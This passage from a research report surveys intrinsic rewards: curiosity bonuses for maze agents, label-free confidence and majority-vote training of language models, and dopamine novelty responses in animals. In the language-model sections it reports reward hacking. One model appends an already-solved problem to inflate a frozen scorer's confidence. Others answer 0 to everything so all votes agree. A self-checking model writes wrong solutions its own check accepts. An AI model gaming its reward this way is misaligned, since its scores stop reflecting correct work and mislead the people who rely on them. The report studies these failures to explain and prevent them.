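The environments are also small. CartPole has four numbers to observe and two possible actions, while Taxi has 500 situations and six actions. Several of the medicine experiments began with a phase that deliberately covered a range of situations, so the agent didn't have to find them by itself. On a harder test with images of handwritten digits, the best version of OHIRL chose correctly 46.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the strongest of the simpler rewards listed. OHIRL has learned useful behaviour in two public tasks without their rewards, but these tests provide little evidence about whether the same preference would suit a robot in a kitchen.

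### Matching the reward to the environment

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the best internal reward depends on the environment. It simulated agents in 100-state mazes with different layouts. Some mazes contained a sink, a room that many paths led into and that was hard to leave. Others contained a source, from which the agent could quickly reach distant places, or a room where actions sometimes had random results.

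Each agent pursued one of six rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's estimates of what its actions will do, so it is closely related to learning progress. Gruaz and colleagues judged the agents by how many states they discovered, how accurately they learned the maze and how evenly they visited it. They also tested how quickly the agents could reach an external reward in three situations that correspond to these goals. The table shows which single reward performed best on average across 135 types of maze.

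| Goal of exploration | Corresponding external reward | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discover every state | Present from the start in an unknown place | Information gain |
| Learn an accurate model | Appears late in an announced place | Information gain |
| Visit all states evenly | Appears late in an unannounced place | Novelty |

The averages hide large differences between mazes. In a maze laid out as a single line, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states. When the path branched repeatedly, it was one of the worst, because the agent sought rarely visited states and neglected actions it had never tried. Novelty had the advantage again when more paths led into a sink, because agents seeking information gain tried every action and kept ending up in the sink. In mazes with a random room, agents seeking surprise eventually spent much of their time in that room.

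A combination of two rewards was much less sensitive to the layout:

r = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, agents were almost always close to the best result on all three goals of exploration. At 0.75, they also came close on all three kinds of external reward. An engineer who doesn't know the layout or the future task could reasonably start with this mixture. However, the agents had perfect memory and planned with a learned model of the maze, and Gruaz and colleagues tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each case. The mixture might do less well in an agent that relies on a neural network and a camera and can't be tuned for each case.

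### When a bonus helps an agent reach the goal

A self-generated reward can be essential without replacing the external one. Burda and colleagues tested agents in a maze of nine rooms that gave a reward only at the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal. When the researchers added a self-generated reward for curiosity, the agents in most trials learned to reach the goal every time.

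*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* examined this effect more closely in August 2026. In one of its tasks, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent can learn from its mistakes if it remembers them. Reaching the end earns a reward of 1.

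In one version, each step off the path also carries a penalty of 1/128. This doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path is never penalised. But an untrained agent has to make mistakes to find the path. Twenty mistakes add up to a penalty of about 0.16 and at first hardly ever lead to the goal, while staying on tiles it knows to be safe carries no penalty. Without a novelty bonus, all the agents learned to stay on safe tiles and never reached the goal in the final tests.

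The experiments tested two per-episode bonuses. E3B gives a graded reward for novelty at each step, and NovelD rewards only some first visits. The table shows average success rates over ten runs for six types of neural network, five of them with memory. The last two columns come from another version of the task, in which the external reward also included 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.

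| Network | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD | Progress reward, no bonus | Progress reward, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| RetNet | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| GRU | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| No memory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

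The bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty. E3B's bonus per step was about 2.6 times the size of the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, yet their success rates were similar. Giving the agents some reason to leave the safe tiles seems to have been enough. They then needed memory to use what they found, and the network without memory gained almost nothing.

When the external reward already covered progress along the path, adding E3B mostly made the agents worse. The frequency of rewards does not fully explain this, because E3B helped in a further version where agents received equally frequent small rewards for returning to familiar tiles. Without a bonus, their success rates in that version were between 0.01 and 0.07, and E3B raised GatedDeltaNet to 0.62 and RetNet to 0.55. A novelty bonus therefore helps most when the external reward defines success but gives little guidance on how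 to achieve it.

In all these versions, the agents with a bonus also trained on the reward of 1 for reaching the end of the path. An agent trained on the bonus alone might reach the end while looking for new tiles, but it would have no particular reason to prefer the end to any other unfamiliar place. The study shows that external reward can be insufficient by itself, but it didn't include an agent trained only on the bonus, so it doesn't show that novelty could replace external reward.

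## Language models rewarded by their own confidence and novelty

Unlike the agents on the invisible path, a language model that answers a question without an answer key gets no response to its attempt. Its reward has to come from its own text or from the probabilities it gave that text. Most rewards of this kind are given for confidence or for agreement among several attempts.

Training a language model on rewards for its own confidence tends to work for a while and then fail. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared five such rewards by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 competition problems. With a reward for agreement, the model was at first as accurate as one trained with the answer key, or more so. Its accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. All five rewards followed this pattern. Tuning delayed the fall, but even with the most stable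 settings, accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps.

### Confidence without correction

A critic can forecast whether an answer will be correct. If it forecasts 0.9 and the answer key gives 0, the error is −0.9 and training lowers the forecast. Confidence is also a kind of forecast, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.9 behaves as if that answer will probably be right. But without an answer key, nothing lowers the 0.9 when the answer is wrong, and a reward for confidence may raise it to 0.95.

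Confidence is a useful reward at the start of this training because of what the model learned earlier from text that people wrote. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar questions, and their confident answers are more often right. Training on confidence relies on this link between confidence and correctness without checking whether it still holds.

### A training step with self-certainty

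Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on a measure called self-certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer:

u = −(1/(T·M)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(M·pₜⱼ)

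Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, M is the vocabulary size, and pₜⱼ is the probability of token j at position t. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The formula does not use the correct answer to the question. Every token counts equally, so a confident "therefore" adds as much to the score as an equally confident final number.

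The rest of the step is a standard method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program turns each score into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

If four answers score 12, 13, 14 and 17, the mean is 14, the standard deviation is 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the tokens of the last answer more likely and those of the first two less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. As with novelty scores rescaled within a batch, tiny differences in confidence produce advantages as large as those from big differences.

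Zhao and colleagues used 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, with seven answers to each. The table shows the percentage Qwen2.5-3B got correct on each test. The first two tests are mathematics, and the last two are programming, which was not part of the training.

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
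| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward came close to training with the answer key in mathematics and did better in programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming gain to longer reasoning, since the reward covers the whole text and not just the result. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Much of that gain must have come from learning to reply properly rather than from learning arithmetic, because the model had begun by producing repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts.

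### A vote among eight answers

The other common reward pays for agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the unlabelled questions of the test it is about to take. It writes many answers to each question, a program extracts the final results, and the most common result y serves as the label:

r = 1 if the answer is y, and 0 otherwise

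Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model makes eight attempts. The table shows three possible votes, with advantages from the GRPO formula.

| The eight answers | Winner | Rewards that match the answer key | Advantage of the winner | Advantage of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9, 15 | 12 | 8 of 8 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 9, 15 | 7 | 2 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7, 7, 12, 9, 15, 20, 3, 41 | 7 | 5 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

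In the last row the vote is wrong, but most of the rewards are right, because 9, 15, 20, 3 and 41 are also wrong and correctly get 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a 30-question contest, one model's votes were initially right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. They see this as a main reason why the method works on hard questions. It can't fully explain the method's success, because the only answer that training makes more likely in the last row is wrong, and training reinforces it more strongly than the right answer in the first row.

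In the main experiments, the model generated 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table gives the average percentage correct before and after training. AMC is another mathematics contest, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
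| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains shrank as the questions got harder. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. On the easiest level, the average answer fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the early ones may have hit the limit before reaching a result.

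### What happens when training continues

The five rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* failed in different ways, and their formulas explain some of the differences. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards were higher when the model's average uncertainty over the answer was lower. Repeating a predictable phrase lowers that average, so the model filled its answers with repetition. The model declined more slowly with the last two rewards, self-certainty and majority voting.

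*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from late in training. After 846 steps on science questions with a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Every attempt earned the full reward because they all agreed on 0.

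Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that giving the same answer to everything maximises this reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the majority vote roughly doubled accuracy on three held-out contests. With two of the training sets, it matched the best results of training with an answer key. On the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with the answer key, and then collapsed. The model wrote near-random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

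Confidence rewards can start to lower accuracy much sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used almost the same set-up as Zhao and colleagues and tracked accuracy during training. For most starting models, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained heavily on mathematics, kept improving.

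They also examined what made up the early gain. The table counts Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on MATH500, where an answer normally has to be in a set format to score.

| Training steps | Right, in the set format | Right, in another format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives a total of 235 for step 40, but that is the number of wrong answers. Its entries add up to 261.) In the first 20 steps the model solved no more problems than before and only presented its solutions in a way that counted. After that it solved fewer. Zhang and colleagues link the decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. The next token is uncertain at these points, so a reward for certainty discourages these words.

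This result makes the table from Zhao and colleagues harder to interpret. The seven-point gain on MATH500 is about what better formatting alone could produce. The programming gains may reflect more than formatting, but the percentages aren't enough to tell.

### Why more questions can make things worse

Collapse depends on how many questions the model trains on. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, models trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed within the same number of steps.

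Part of the reason is that the model soon stops learning from a small set of questions. Once all eight answers to a question agree, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the question no longer changes the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this explanation for test sets like AIME's 30 questions, where the model settled on one answer per question and accuracy held up.

That doesn't explain why the answers to different questions should merge. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. Imagine questions with two possible answers, A and B, where half the questions lean each way. The model takes three samples per question and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of the answer a question leans towards, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

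F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is 0 at p = 0.5, rises to a maximum of 0.096 at about p = 0.79, and falls back to 0 at p = 1. If all the questions also share a setting, such as a general preference for writing A, their pushes on it cancel while the two halves balance. If chance then tilts the setting slightly towards A, the model becomes a little more confident on the questions that lean towards A, and these push harder as long as they are below 0.79. It becomes less confident on the questions that lean towards B, and these push more weakly, so the tilt grows.

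The tilt stops growing once the questions are confident enough, which makes the outcome a race. Each question gets only a 1/N share of the training when there are N questions, so with more of them each takes longer to become confident. The shared setting gets the signal from all of them and moves just as fast as before. Ding estimates the number of questions at which the tilt wins as

N ≈ ln(1/δ)/(λ² ln[0.096/F(p)])

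where δ is the size of the initial tilt, λ is how strongly the shared setting moves each answer, and p is the starting confidence. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 660 questions if p starts at 0.6, and about 3,400 if it starts at 0.7. Less confident models should therefore collapse with fewer questions.

In a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and putting it back caused collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism, at least at this scale. When extended to real networks, the formula ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse. Rewarding variety among the answers in a batch stopped the model giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell, because the instability moved to another pattern that the questions shared.

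### Does training only sharpen what the model already favours?

A common explanation for both the rise and the fall is sharpening: training makes the model's favourite answer more likely, whether or not it is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* puts this into a formula for the majority vote. If the favourite has probability p and the program trained on that vote until nothing more changed, the new probability would be

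p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. Real training goes only part of the way in each step. Suppose the favourite answer, 7, starts at 0.40 and the right answer, 12, at 0.25. With β = 1, three full rounds take the favourite to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93, and the right answer falls to 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. If 12 had been the favourite, the same arithmetic would have made the model nearly always right.

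The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote. With few samples, a less common answer may win by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from the case where the model's most common answer is wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the first kind of error.

The formula's developers tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it started with, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two others went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. Sharpening therefore describes the results on single problems well.

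Training a model on problems where it rewards wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. The same researchers picked six problems on which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, trained a model on each, and tested it on two problems it hadn't practised. Training reinforced the errors, but the answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. In another run, the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of 32 practice problems at the start, and on all of them after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

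These results are hard to explain if the benefit comes from the votes being correct. Zhang and colleagues' counts make it plausible that a model can learn something useful from a wrongly labelled problem, such as finishing its answer and putting it in the right format. On the test problems, sharpening may also have helped answers that were already close to winning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) asks whether vote rewards and answer-key rewards push a model in partly the same direction over a whole batch, and says it "remains unsettled" when label-free training works.

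The results of Zuo and colleagues also conflict with the assumption that each question's majority answer stays the same throughout training. If it did, the trained model could never be more accurate than the starting model's majority votes, but on AMC a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above that level. The majorities on some questions must have changed from wrong to right. Improvement on one question seems to carry over to others, and the program takes new votes as the model improves.

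The starting model matters too, though studies disagree about how. Zhang and colleagues got little or no gain from models that had already been trained to follow instructions, and they suggest that such models are too certain at the start to benefit. Zuo and colleagues got clear gains from several such models, but they based the reward on votes instead of self-certainty and trained on the test questions themselves. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, fine-tuned models also trained for longer before failing, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. An uncertain model may have more to gain early in training but be more likely to fail later. The study proposes using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key, and across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more. It describes this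 test as label-free, but it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones, which can't be checked without an answer key.

### What would count as a new ability

Accuracy on a single attempt, called pass@1, can't distinguish a new ability from a sharper preference for answers the model already favoured. A better measure is pass@k, the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a question one time in 20, it has an 81% chance of solving it within 32 attempts. Sharpening could raise its pass@1 on that question from 5% to nearly 100%, but could raise its pass@32 by at most 19 percentage points. On a question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening would lower both.

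Convincing evidence of a new ability would therefore be a higher pass@k than the starting model's at large k, on questions neither model was trained on, without counting format errors against either. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable because enough guesses will always include the right letter. Even then, a model's success rate might have risen from one in a thousand to one in 20, and whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

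This is a demanding standard. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which even training with an answer key raised only pass@1. The main results for self-certainty and majority voting are accuracies on single attempts, or averages of them, so they don't show whether either method meets the standard. Beating the starting model's majority vote is stronger evidence than a gain in pass@1 alone, but the correct answer may have been among the starting model's 64 samples even when it lost the vote.

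### Paying for unusual answers

Rewards for novelty work against sharpening. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is e raised to the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A text whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. A confidence reward favours the first text, whereas *CDE* (Dai et al., 2025) adds a bonus for answers with high perplexity. By itself this bonus would reward gibberish, so it needs a second reward that depends on whether the answer is right.

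Their other bonus is a form of critic disagreement, which was used earlier in Atari games. Several small output layers, or heads, share one language model. Each head trains on a different sample of the data and predicts the reward from the text so far. The bonus is the standard deviation of these predictions rather than of the TD errors. It also needs an external reward for the heads to predict.

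Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, reward novelty only when a checker has approved the answer. They trained OLMo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on mathematics. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, then rewarded it for solving the puzzles. They found that this second stage made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and backtrack 80% less often on hard mathematics problems.

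Their bonus compares each solution with a frozen copy of the model from before the second stage. The program finds the 100 tokens that the copy considers least likely and averages their −ln p to get a score s. It then compares s with the scores of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle:

r′ = r + 0.1 × (s − mean)/(standard deviation), for correct solutions only

The program limits the fraction to between −2 and 2, so novelty can change the reward by at most 0.2. It uses only 100 tokens because a solution can run to 25,000, most of them routine, and an average over all of them would hardly differ between solutions.

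The table gives percentages on two mathematics tests. OlymMATH-Hard has 100 problems.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Then reward for solving puzzles | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| The same, with novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

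On OlymMATH-Hard, the bonus hardly changed pass@1 but raised pass@32 by seven points, as we would expect if the model had kept more ways of solving a problem. Both versions solved 20 of the same problems. The version with the bonus solved 16 others, and the version without it solved 9 others. However, chance could easily produce a split of 16 to 9, and the results come from one starting model.

The explanation is also incomplete. On the 16 problems that only the novelty version solved, only 3 of the 24 successful attempts contained the sequences of steps that mark a change of approach, though this was a higher share than among the failed attempts (8 of 488).

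Because the reference copy never changes, this kind of novelty reward doesn't shrink with repetition, as one based on visit counts does. A method that has become routine for the model can still count as novel when measured against the copy. Maniparambil and colleagues intend this, since a reference that followed the model would keep changing what counts as novel. However, a model could also raise its novelty score by putting odd phrases into an otherwise ordinary correct solution.

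### Frozen scorers, frozen labels and outside checkers

Freezing the source of a reward can help or harm training, depending on whether the designer freezes the scorer or the labels. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to append an already solved problem to its answers. The easy text raised its self-certainty score, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their test. Shafayat and colleagues instead had the starting model vote once on the answers and kept the results as fixed labels. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy. A model can raise its score from a frozen scorer by adding irrelevant text, but a frozen label rewards only a matching answer.

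Other fixes also need no answer key. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the questions where the model's answers had the clearest majorities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to basing the reward on a single view of the question. It adds another view, such as a rephrased version, so that a model can't earn the reward just by repeating the same answer to one wording.

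The more dependable fixes reintroduce external feedback. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could decide when to stop training using answers to 1% of the training problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that using true labels for selected questions substantially reduced collapse. The table shows where each method uses an outside check during training.

| Method | What earns the reward | Outside check |
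|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Confidence in each token | None |
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | None |
| Majority vote with early stopping | The same | A small labelled set decides when to stop |
| *When Self-Belief Misleads* | Agreement, or the true answer | Labels for selected questions |
| *CDE* | Correct answers, with bonuses for perplexity and critic disagreement | Every answer |
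| Novelty bonus on puzzles | Solved puzzles, with a bonus for unusual solutions | Every solution |

A model that checks its own work is a borderline case. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged separately whether it was correct, and that judgement was the reward. This worked much better than a confidence reward. The judgements became less reliable around step 200, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but they recovered while true accuracy kept rising. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, whereas the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

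The study classes this as an external reward because checking a sum is easier than finding one. But under this report's definitions it is self-generated, because the model itself does the checking. A program that did the arithmetic, ran code against tests or verified a formal proof would be an outside checker, and its results would stay equally reliable however much the model changed.

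## Novelty, habituation and dopamine in animals and people

Animals also learn without being given correct answers, though their bodies provide some feedback on their actions, since food relieves hunger and injuries hurt. Their brains also respond to events that are just new or unexpected. Most of the evidence for this concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release in short bursts. Much of this dopamine is released in the striatum, a region deep in the front half of the brain that helps to select actions.

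### Bursts that resemble a TD error

In *Dopamine*, Kakade and Dayan (2002) describe recordings from monkeys that had to press a lever after a sound to get juice. At first, dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the neurons fired at the sound instead. In another experiment, when an expected reward failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the reward was due.

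The TD error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 2, and ignore discounting because the trial is short. Before learning, the error is 0 at the sound and 2 at the juice. After learning, the value estimate jumps from 0 to 2 at the sound, so the error there is 2. If the juice comes, the error is then 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, and if it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

Newer work has looked for the circuit that does this subtraction. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on mouse experiments by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard. After an odour, the team used light to stimulate the fibres of dopamine neurons directly, instead of giving water. Some neurons in the striatum, called D1 neurons, came to respond to the odour. When the researchers stimulated D1 neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet, which is roughly equivalent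 to subtracting the previous value from the present one. This also happened in untrained mice, so the circuit seems to exist before any learning.

Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, proposes a rival to the TD account, in which dopamine signals whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one. His theory also involves a difference between present and previous values, so finding a circuit that subtracts doesn't rule it out. Another neuroscientist, Kauê Costa, points out that Uchida's team measured facial expressions and has yet to show that stimulating the circuit changes what mice choose. The TD formula represents a reward's worth as r, and Nathaniel Daw of Princeton says it is also still unclear how the brain determines that worth.

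### Responses to new things without a reward

Dopamine neurons also fire in response to things that have never led to a reward. Kakade and Dayan cite recordings from cats in which an unfamiliar tone made the neurons fire a burst and then drop below their normal rate. This response persisted for many trials. *Glutamatergic dysfunction leads to a hyper-dopaminergic phenotype through deficits in short-term habituation* reports that a neutral light triggered the release of about as much dopamine in mice as a sugar reward did. The light had the same effect on mice that had never received a reward in the test chamber.

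The dopamine response to novelty usually fades with repetition. In *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from 58 dopamine neurons in monkeys learning which new pictures predicted juice. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, firing declined as the picture became familiar and did not depend on the chance of juice. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, firing in trained monkeys reflected the chance of juice. The same neurons may therefore signal novelty and then expected reward in quick succession.

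How fast the dopamine response fades depends on the brain region and the time between stimuli. *Habituation of the responsiveness of mesolimbic and mesocortical dopamine transmission* (De Luca, 2014) reviews experiments in which a single earlier taste of a food reduced rats' dopamine response to it in one part of the striatum, but not in a neighbouring part or in the prefrontal cortex. In *Ventral striatum dopamine release encodes unique properties of visual stimuli in mice*, the response to flashes of light faded rapidly when they came 10 to 100 milliseconds apart, but did not fade when they came 90 to 180 seconds apart. Long gaps give the response time to recover, as in Stanley's equation, but they also make each flash harder to predict, so the result fits both novelty and surprise as explanations.

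Some researchers doubt that novelty itself causes the dopamine bursts. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, dopamine neurons respond to physically intense stimuli, and novelty only changes the size of the response. If so, a new but faint stimulus should have little effect.

### A bonus that adds reward and one that only redirects learning

Kakade and Dayan suggest that dopamine neurons report a TD error with a bonus for novelty mixed in, and they consider two forms of bonus. A novelty bonus, n, is an extra reward:

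δ = r + n + V(s′) − V(s)

A shaping bonus comes from a potential φ, which is high for new stimuli. Only changes in the potential enter the error:

δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a new tone sounds at an unpredictable moment and leads to nothing. A novelty bonus of 1 divided by the trial number produces a burst of 1 on the first trial and 0.5 on the second. A shaping bonus with a potential of 1 during the tone produces an error of +1 when the tone starts and −1 when it ends. The animal then learns a negative value for the tone, which gradually cancels the potential. The table shows the errors if each update corrects 30% of the error.

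| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus, tone starts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Novelty bonus, tone ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping bonus, tone starts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Shaping bonus, tone ends | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.49 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Both bursts fade. The novelty bonus shrinks because the tone becomes familiar, while the shaping bonus stays the same and ordinary learning cancels its effect.

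The burst and dip in the cats' neurons look like the effect of a shaping bonus, but a novelty bonus that lasts slightly longer can also produce a small dip after a few trials. This happens because the value estimate lags behind the fading reward, as it did in the corridor. A dip on the first trial would be evidence for the shaping bonus, but Kakade and Dayan say the cat data are unclear for the early trials.

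Whether novelty can replace other rewards depends partly on whether it acts as a shaping bonus or a novelty bonus. A shaping bonus rewards changes in a potential, which is a value assigned to each state. If the potential is fixed, these changes cancel out over a trial, so the bonus can influence what an animal tries first but not which behaviour is best. This may not hold if the potential shrinks as states become familiar. A novelty bonus rewards visiting new things for their own sake, and can draw an animal away from the best behaviour if it fades too slowly.

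Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013) point out in *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements* that rats will learn an action whose only effect is to switch on a light. They do it less after long training. This shows that a neutral event can reinforce an action, but it fits either bonus, since each produces a burst just after the action that fades with training.

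### Dopamine as a measure of uncertainty

Wang and colleagues give the novelty signal a different job. In their model, the striatum learns the average reward Q from each option and also how much its rewards vary, S. The dopamine signal D then controls how much that variation counts in a choice:

choice value = Q + λDS

where λ is a constant. If D falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the animal has chosen the option, then DS is S/√N. This is a standard measure of how uncertain an average is.

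Suppose a monkey has tried two kinds of fruit four times each. The reward from the first typically varies by 4 and from the second by 1. With λ = 1, uncertainty adds 2 to the first fruit's choice value and 0.5 to the second's. A novelty bonus based on counts would add the same amount to both. After 100 tries of each, the uncertainty additions fall to 0.4 and 0.1.

The recorded neurons' early response fell faster than the predicted 1/√N and levelled off above zero. The model, revised to use these measurements, therefore predicts a lasting preference for variable rewards even when nothing remains to learn. It explained people's choices in a two-option gambling task about as well as a standard statistical model of learning, or better, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. The comparison did not include a model with a simple novelty bonus, so it doesn't show that dopamine represents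 uncertainty rather than extra reward.

### Temporary rewards for learning a skill

Peter Redgrave and colleagues argue that dopamine bursts come too soon to reflect an event's value, often before the animal has looked at the event. In their theory, the bursts help the animal discover which of its movements caused the event. Mirolli and colleagues combine this idea with the TD account. They propose that unexpected events provide temporary rewards that teach new actions, while food and similar benefits provide permanent rewards that determine which actions the animal keeps using.

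They also argue that the temporary reward depends on surprise rather than novelty. In one experiment, rats had seen a light beforehand, so it was familiar, but its appearance was still unexpected. The earlier exposure did not significantly reduce the light's power to reward them.

To test whether the combination could work, they simulated a robot with a moving eye, a two-jointed arm and a mouth. To eat, it had to look at a piece of food placed at random on a table, reach for it, grasp it and bring it to its mouth. Eating earned 15. Looking at the food and touching it each earned

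r = max(0, A − P)

where A is 1 when the event happens and P is a predictor's forecast of it, between 0 and 1. An unexpected touch (P = 0.1) earns 0.9, while a well-predicted one (P = 0.95) earns 0.05.

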